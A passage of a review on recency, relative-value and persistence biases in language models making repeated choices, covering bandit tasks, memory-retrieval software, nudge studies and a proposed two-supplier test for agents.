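### Fixed and drifting payoffs

Every choice counts in the two tasks that Zhang and colleagues used to compare people with language models. In the fixed task, 45 people each played 20 games of ten rounds with two options. Another task, with four drifting options, had 31 participants. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each tested with and without an instruction to think out loud, and the reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

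The fitted formula separates random exploration, which is inconsistency in choosing the option that seems best, from directed exploration, which is a preference for options whose value is uncertain. People used both. In the fixed task, models that answered immediately did little directed exploration, and reasoning generally brought them closer to people. At its high setting, o3-mini did more directed exploration than people did.

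The fixed task was too easy for this to affect earnings much. The average payoffs of the two options usually differed by far more than the random noise in a single payoff. A player who tried each option once and then stuck with the one that paid more would choose the better option about 90% of the time. Differences in total earnings among people and models amounted to about one wrong choice per game. The task is also a poor test of recency bias, because even a player who used only the latest payoff from each option would rarely choose the worse one.

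In the drifting task, people lost less potential reward than any of the models or the standard algorithms. Reasoning reduced the models' losses substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to people. But even the reasoning models did almost no directed exploration, which loses reward when payoffs drift because an option that was poor 50 rounds ago may now be the best.

People chose the option with the best estimated payoff at a fairly steady rate, while the models' rate peaked around round 50 and then changed as the payoffs moved. A standard algorithm designed for fixed payoffs had a similar early peak. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models at first committed to an option as if the payoffs were fixed. If so, these models gave old payoffs too much weight, the opposite of recency bias. But persistence could produce the same pattern, and they did not compare how strongly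 people and models weighted recent payoffs.

In both Zhang and colleagues' drifting task and the four-button task, the models' exploration depended too little on what they had already learned. Reasoning improved their use of the evidence they already had more than their choice of what to explore next.

### Does position in the text explain the biases?

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and the words just before it are often the best guide. The opening can also matter throughout, because it sets the topic. A model trained this way might give extra weight to whatever comes last or first in its prompt, and the last item in an outcome history is usually the latest payoff.

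*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* supports part of this explanation. The opponent chose at random between two actions with fixed probabilities, and the paper used programs called probes to recover its moves from Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity. The first and last moves were the easiest to recover, and the probes needed only about 20 passes through their training data to do so almost perfectly.

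But a probe can recover information that the model does not use. Researchers train the probe separately to detect specific information, while the model has to choose an action without that help. In the same study, probes used the activity of Llama and two other models to estimate how often the opponent played each action. Playing the best reply to each estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play.

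The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to resemble a belief that the opponent was using a different strategy. The models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, so the recovered information influenced the choice, but not reliably. The models often gave the best reply a probability above 90% when it was called A, but the probability was much lower when it was called B. The researchers did not change the activity that represented the first or last move alone, so the experiment does not show that those moves had more influence than the middle ones.

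Another result from the study counts against a general preference for the latest evidence. In some games, the prompt described two possible types of opponent. The researchers compared each change in the model's decoded belief with the change Bayes' rule requires. Llama's changes were about the right size in early rounds but too small later, so it gave later moves too little weight.

The memory values in Guiomar and colleagues' study also vary too much for a simple position effect to explain them. Among all 28 models at their lower or only reasoning setting, 14 gave more weight to late evidence and 14 to early evidence. GPT-4o mini is the most informative case because it usually followed the latest outcome in Horowitz and Plonsky's study. In the four-button task, its memory parameter was −0.254, which gives the tenth colour only about 10% of the weight of the first. Part of this apparent preference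 for early evidence may be persistence that the formula missed, since the formula accounts only for the last press. Still, GPT-4o mini did not favour the latest evidence in every task.

An explanation that allows for extra weight at both ends of a text is consistent with all these results, but it does not predict which end will have more weight. It fits relative-value bias somewhat better, since putting each payoff on its own line almost removed the bias in GPT-4 Turbo, although this change made little difference to Llama 2 70B.

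### Do models imitate human biases?

Language models learn from text written by people, who have biases and write about them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B adopt human behaviour described in a prompt.

In one experiment, models read a prompt about two invented currencies of equal value, one of which people preferred. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other with equal probability. When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it only if it was in the preferred currency. When it was 5, 17% still did so, even though following people's preference would halve the expected payoff.

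The models also copied preferences that people's choices did not show. In a second experiment, the prompt said that people chose 12 units of one currency over 11 of the other. The currencies were equal in value, so people could make this choice without preferring either one. The effect was still about as strong, and GPT-4o wrote in every response that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

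The other experiments concerned loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models reports of invented experiments in which people were either loss-averse or unusually willing to risk losses. After reading about loss-averse people, Qwen weighed losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains. After reading the opposite report, it weighed losses slightly less than gains. The result was almost the same whether the report described 43 people or 10,583.

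Calling the behaviour a bias did not prevent imitation. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains with no scientific text, 1.79 times after reading the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 times after an abstract that reported almost none. Qwen's values changed much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. These figures probably overstate spontaneous imitation, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which a model could reasonably have understood as an instruction to choose like the people in the text.

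These experiments show that a description of human behaviour in the prompt can change a model's choices. They do not show that similar descriptions in the training data caused the biases in repeated-choice tasks, where the prompt does not include any information about what other people did. They also did not test recency or relative value.

The models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested showed neither the wave in people's reactions to rare payoffs nor people's tendency to switch after pleasant surprises. If the models' recency bias came from imitating people's actual patterns of choice, they should have reproduced some of this. They could instead have learned a simplified description, such as "people chase recent results", and followed it more strictly than people do. Yechiam and Tarabeih's results suggest that this is possible, but nobody has tested it for recency.

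Relative-value bias is easier to reconcile with imitation because people and models make similar mistakes. Gemma 7B, which had no chat training, also showed the bias when the prompt spelled out the comparisons, so training on ordinary text may be enough to produce it. But the model could have learned to follow comparisons in text without copying biased human choices.

Centaur, a model trained on human choices, provides weak evidence against imitation as the cause of the biases. Both versions that Guiomar and colleagues tested did barely better than guessing in the four-button task and far worse than people. Training on human choices from other experiments did not make them use evidence as people do in this one. However, both versions had to answer with a single token, which may have hidden some of their ability.

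### Do models answer without working out the averages?

A model that has to answer at once may not calculate each option's average payoff. It might instead rely on something easier to find in the text, such as the latest payoff, the winner of each comparison or its own last choice. If so, the biases should shrink when the model calculates the averages before it chooses.

Hayes and colleagues' results fit this prediction well, since asking for expected payoffs nearly removed relative-value bias while asking for ratings of feelings reduced it much less. The improvement in Guiomar and colleagues' study also fits. In one 15-round game, gpt-oss-20b at low effort wrote only that button C had shown red twice, which happened in the first two rounds, and chose C. With extended reasoning, it listed all 15 results, counted red in five of seven presses for C and three of four for A, and correctly chose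 A.

This is only one game, and a written calculation does not always show how a model reached its answer. But judgement errors dropped so much across thousands of games that the calculation, or something equivalent to it, probably helped.

It seems that models can sometimes combine the whole history of payoffs without written reasoning, so the explanation is too strong if it rules this out. GPT-4 Turbo chose well without explaining its choices when each payoff had its own line, and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved over 100 rounds in two of Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks while answering with single letters. Both must have used more than the latest payoff or the latest comparison. This ability seems to depend heavily on how the prompt presents the history.

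In the probing study, probes could read the opponent's strategy from Llama's activity. A similar program came close to the same accuracy when it received only the raw list of moves, so the probe may have done the counting itself, using moves that Llama had stored separately. This leaves open whether the models failed to calculate the frequencies or calculated them but failed to act on them.

A missing calculation is the best supported of the three explanations, because errors shrank when experimenters changed how much models reason. But it doesn't explain why one model falls back on the latest payoff and another on its own last choice. Position, layout, the type of feedback and the copying of frequent actions described in the previous section could all contribute to that difference.

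Reasoning also helps only if the model chooses the right calculation. Counting every colour equally is correct in the four-button task. In Zhang and colleagues' drifting task, a plain average gives old payoffs too much weight, which may partly explain why people kept their advantage there.

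## What these experiments show about agents in use

A company might use a language-model agent to choose suppliers or software tools repeatedly. If a model follows the latest payoff when it plays slot machines, the agent might also drop a good supplier after one late delivery. This prediction assumes that the agent runs on the same model, reads a similar history, answers in a similar format and faces similar stakes.

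### From slot machines to agents

Agents in use rarely run on the models tested in these experiments. The clearest evidence of recency bias comes from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the clearest evidence of relative-value bias comes from GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models have overtaken all three. The same model can also behave differently from task to task. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instructed three models to care only about the environment, then estimated from their choices how much weight they gave it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average weight was 0.985 in a game about preventing a shared loss but only 0.423 in a game about sharing a limited resource.

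An agent's history also differs from a slot-machine prompt, which lists every payoff as a number. The agent may have to work out for itself that something went wrong, and it can't overreact to a failure it hasn't noticed. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 327 retail tasks and a library of 1,665 tools, some of which they disabled or replaced. GPT-5.4 solved 52% of the tasks when nothing was blocked and 11% under the most severe disruption. Agents had particular trouble when a broken tool gave no error message. In one of the paper's examples, a tool that should report the status of a refund returns the word "tuna".

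Most of the experiments that found these biases required an immediate answer. Agents in use can often reason at length, which reduced several of the biases, and many can run code. A short program can average 10,000 deliveries with equal weight. But this prevents recency bias only if the agent runs the program, gives it the whole record and follows the result.

The points a model earns in these games have no value outside them. Ho and colleagues wrote versions of their card game about treasure chests, investments and treatments for a sick patient, but in all three the consequences existed only in the text. None of the experiments described so far tested whether models choose more carefully when a mistake does real damage. The slot-machine results are therefore a good reason to test an agent for these biases, but we can't predict from them whether the agent will have the biases or how strong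 they will be.

### Recency added by software

The software around a model determines which parts of the past the model reads. When a record grows too long, the software may delete the earliest messages, replace them with a summary, or store them and retrieve a few for each decision. Any of these methods can give recent outcomes more weight, even if the model weighs everything it reads equally. If the software keeps only the last 20 of 200 deliveries, a model that takes a plain average gives each of those 20 a weight of 1/20 and the other 180 a weight of zero.

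Memory search can have a similar effect. The software scores every stored note and passes the best few to the model. Suppose it uses this invented formula:

score = relevance × 0.9^(age in days)

Relevance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a note matches the agent's question. The agent is deciding whether to reorder from a supplier. A summary of 200 deliveries, written 30 days ago, has a relevance of 1. A note about one late delivery yesterday has a relevance of 0.4. Their scores are

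summary: 1 × 0.9^30 = 0.04

late delivery: 0.4 × 0.9^1 = 0.36

If the search returns only the highest-scoring note, the model reads about one late delivery but not the other 200. With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the scores become 0.74 and 0.40, and the model reads the summary. Anyone who saw only the agent's choices could easily mistake the effect of this setting for a bias in the model.

Turning to other tools after a failure can be useful when the failed tool is probably still broken. *RATED* (2026) describes a tool search that reorders its candidates when a tool fails, which kept the selection of faulty tools below 3% in tests. By contrast, *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times, so an agent that keeps calling a broken tool may only be doing what its software requires.

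One agent in Ho and colleagues' card game relied on a strategy note, which it regularly updated after reading only the existing note and the last three rounds. Two of the four decks have rare but large penalties, so three draws in a row from one of them usually contain no penalty. Unless the note mentions an older penalty, the agent can't take it into account in the next update.

The short record did not ruin the agent's choices. The table compares this agent with one that read every past round. Scores are the number of choices from good decks minus the number from bad decks in rounds 21 to 40, averaged over 18 games, so the highest possible score is 20.

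| Model | Reads every past round | Updates a note from the last three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.9 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.7 | 1.8 |

The notes seem to have kept enough of the older evidence. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the short record, because only the agent with notes wrote about its strategy, and scores varied a lot from game to game.

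### Choosing a tool after a failure

Notes can also give a recent failure more influence. In Nakayashiki's test, current models almost never abandoned a reliable tool after one chance failure, but they did so in 11.6% of cases after reading a lesson they had written about the failure.

Part of this effect came from the instructions for writing the lesson. The software used one instruction after a success and another after a failure, and the failure version asked for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". When Nakayashiki added three sentences asking the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand, the rate fell to 7.5%. A single instruction for both outcomes, which also let the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. The models and the tools' records were the same each time, so the changes in wording lowered the rate, although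 the last version changed two things at once.

The models mainly carried forward a reaction to failure. A general recency bias should also make them favour a bad tool that has just succeeded by luck, but lessons about lucky successes had almost no such effect.

Even a clear bias may cause few extra failures. Suppose the better tool succeeds 90% of the time and the worse one 60%. An agent that picks the worse tool in 11.6% of the runs after the better one fails will have about 3.5 extra failures per 100 such runs (0.116 × 0.30 ≈ 0.035). Only one run in ten follows a failure of the better tool, so the total is about 3.5 extra failures per 1,000 runs. The same bias would do far more harm if each choice committed the company for a year.

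### Longer and more realistic tasks

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested how the number of past rounds agents see affects their cooperation. Two or three copies of the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. In each game, a player can gain in the current round by exploiting the others, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Seven open models saw between 0 and 80 past rounds and reasoned in writing before each choice.

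Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when shown two past rounds and 21% when shown 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90% at every history length of two or more rounds.

These results bear on recency because a player who follows only the latest round should choose the same way whether the prompt shows two rounds or 80. Liu and colleagues tested recency more directly in a second experiment, where they kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. In a game about trust, cooperation rose from 7% to 97% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 10% to 84% for Gemma 3 12B. Rounds older than the last two must have strongly influenced these models.

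That rules out the last-outcome rule for them, but not a milder recency bias. When the researchers left more real rounds in place, they changed both the number of betrayals in the history and how far back they went. To measure recency bias, the researchers would have had to put the same betrayals early in some histories and late in others. It is also unclear how much weight old rounds deserve in such a game. Unlike a slot machine, a partner reacts to the player, and an old betrayal may help to predict the next one.

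The loss of trust still lowered Gemma's average payoff in the trust game, from 8.6 points per round with two past rounds in view to 5.2 with 80, so software that deleted old rounds would have helped it. Reasoning did not always help. With 80 rounds in view, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in the trust game when it answered at once, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first, the largest such drop in the study.

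Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports that language models respond to them far more strongly than people do. In the study's game, several baskets hold hidden numbers of prizes, and the player spends points to reveal some of the numbers before picking a basket. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the game.

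*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people accepted a preselected basket about 88% of the time, while several of the 14 models did so 99% to 100% of the time. When the game made unhelpful information cheaper to reveal, people used it 57% of the time and most models used it 83% to 100% of the time.

The study shows only that models are sensitive to context. It isn't evidence of recency bias, because every game has new baskets and so there are no past payoffs to overweight. It isn't evidence of relative-value bias either, because that requires a preference that carries over from earlier comparisons. One result also suggests that models don't simply follow the latest text. When a suggestion came after the player had picked a basket, people accepted it 25% of the time and some models only 7% to 13%, perhaps because those models were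 sticking to their first choice.

More realistic tasks give similar results. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found that agents respond to nudges when they shop online. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents operated a screen as a person would. Preselecting a product raised its share of choices from about 50% to 92%, or to 86% when the agents reasoned at length. But more reasoning made the agents more susceptible to nudges based on social influence.

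### Why choices alone do not reveal preferences

An agent that keeps ordering from supplier A may value A more highly, or it may just repeat its last order. Abels and colleagues' method allows for both. With two options, and leaving out its other terms, the chance of choosing A again after choosing it last time is

1 / (1 + exp(−(precision × value difference + repetition)))

Precision is another name for the inverse temperature, and repetition is a fixed bonus for the option chosen last. With a precision of 1, an agent that last chose A chooses it again 88% of the time if A is worth 2 more than B and there is no repetition bonus. It repeats A just as often if the two options are worth the same and the bonus is 2.

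An agent that values A more and one that tends to repeat its last choice behave differently only after choosing B. The first then returns to A 88% of the time, and the second 12% of the time. If an agent has never chosen B, no number of past choices can show which explanation is correct.

The full method also allows for short-sighted planning and occasional random choices, and it estimates all these quantities together with the agent's preferences. Abels and colleagues applied it to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which played three games lasting one to five rounds with a scripted partner. The models also completed 15 sets of one-off choices of the kind economists use to measure preferences.

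Without instructions about what to value, all three models seemed to value a partner's payoff about as much as their own in the one-off choices, but they gave it almost no weight in the games. A researcher would have called the models generous from the one-off choices alone, or selfish from the games alone. The jointly fitted formula also predicted new choices better than a formula that assumed the models followed their instructions perfectly. When the researchers carried the fitted formula over from one game to another, it was usually at least as accurate as the one that assumed perfect compliance.

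Abels and colleagues caution that fitting preferences and errors together does not guarantee a unique division between them. Their formula also has no learning rate, because the prompts disclosed how the partner would behave, leaving the models little to learn from past payoffs. To study recency or relative value, researchers would have to add terms for both and collect choices that distinguish the two.

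### A test with two suppliers

No published study appears to have tested how agents choose between suppliers after a recent failure. The stock-ordering experiments are similar, but they tested how much a model orders, not which supplier it chooses. A suitable test would compare prompts that differ in only one respect.

The agent reads six weeks of delivery scores for two suppliers and chooses one supplier for the next order. According to the prompt, neither supplier has changed, and a good or bad week doesn't affect the next.

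| Supplier | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

To test for recency bias, the experimenter reverses the order of the weeks but keeps each week's two scores together. The totals stay the same, so A keeps its advantage over B. A learner that starts from the first scores and has a learning rate of 0.5 prefers B in the original order, by 6.7 to 5.1, and A in the reversed order, by 8.5 to 5.3. A has the higher plain average in both orders.

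Testing for relative-value bias requires two more suppliers, C and D. Each supplier gets the same score every week, with A at 7, B at 6, C at 5 and D at 8. One prompt lists A's record beside C's and B's beside D's, so A is the better of its pair and B is the worse. The other prompt swaps C and D, which reverses those rankings. The agent then chooses between A and B. Because the scores are constant, recency cannot explain a difference between the choices under the two prompts. Under the mixed rule described earlier, the agent switches from A to B in the second prompt if the weight on relative value is above 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25.

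To test for persistence, the experimenter returns to the six-week table and adds a line to one version saying that the agent ordered from B in five of the six weeks. Both versions show both suppliers' scores, so they give the same information about payoffs. The prompt should also say that the agent knew nothing more about the suppliers when it placed those orders.

| Change to the prompt | Evidence of bias | What the opposite result would mean |
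|---|---|---|
| Reverse the weeks | The agent chooses A less often when its poor weeks come last: recency bias | It gives early weeks too much weight |
| Swap C and D | It chooses A less often beside the stronger supplier, D: relative-value bias | It may treat a strong neighbour as a sign of quality |
| Show past orders | It chooses B more often: persistence | It tends to switch away from its usual supplier |

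If the agent chooses B more often when it sees its past orders, the experimenter can repeat the test with the "someone else" wording described earlier to check whether the agent favours its own choices or just copies the name it sees most often.

If a change makes no difference, the interpretation depends on how often the agent chooses A. An agent that nearly always chooses A may have a bias too weak to overcome a one-point difference, so the experimenter should repeat the test with closer averages. An agent that chooses A about half the time may only be guessing. The experimenter should also vary the suppliers' names and their order in the prompt. As in the crossed experiment proposed earlier, 200 choices per version should be enough.

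The experimenter should run the test twice, once with the full record in the prompt and once through the agent's own memory software, and save the exact text the model receives each time. If reversing the order of the weeks changes the choices only when the memory software is running, the software is causing the recency bias. The fix is then to change what the software deletes or retrieves, since a different model would receive the same incomplete record.
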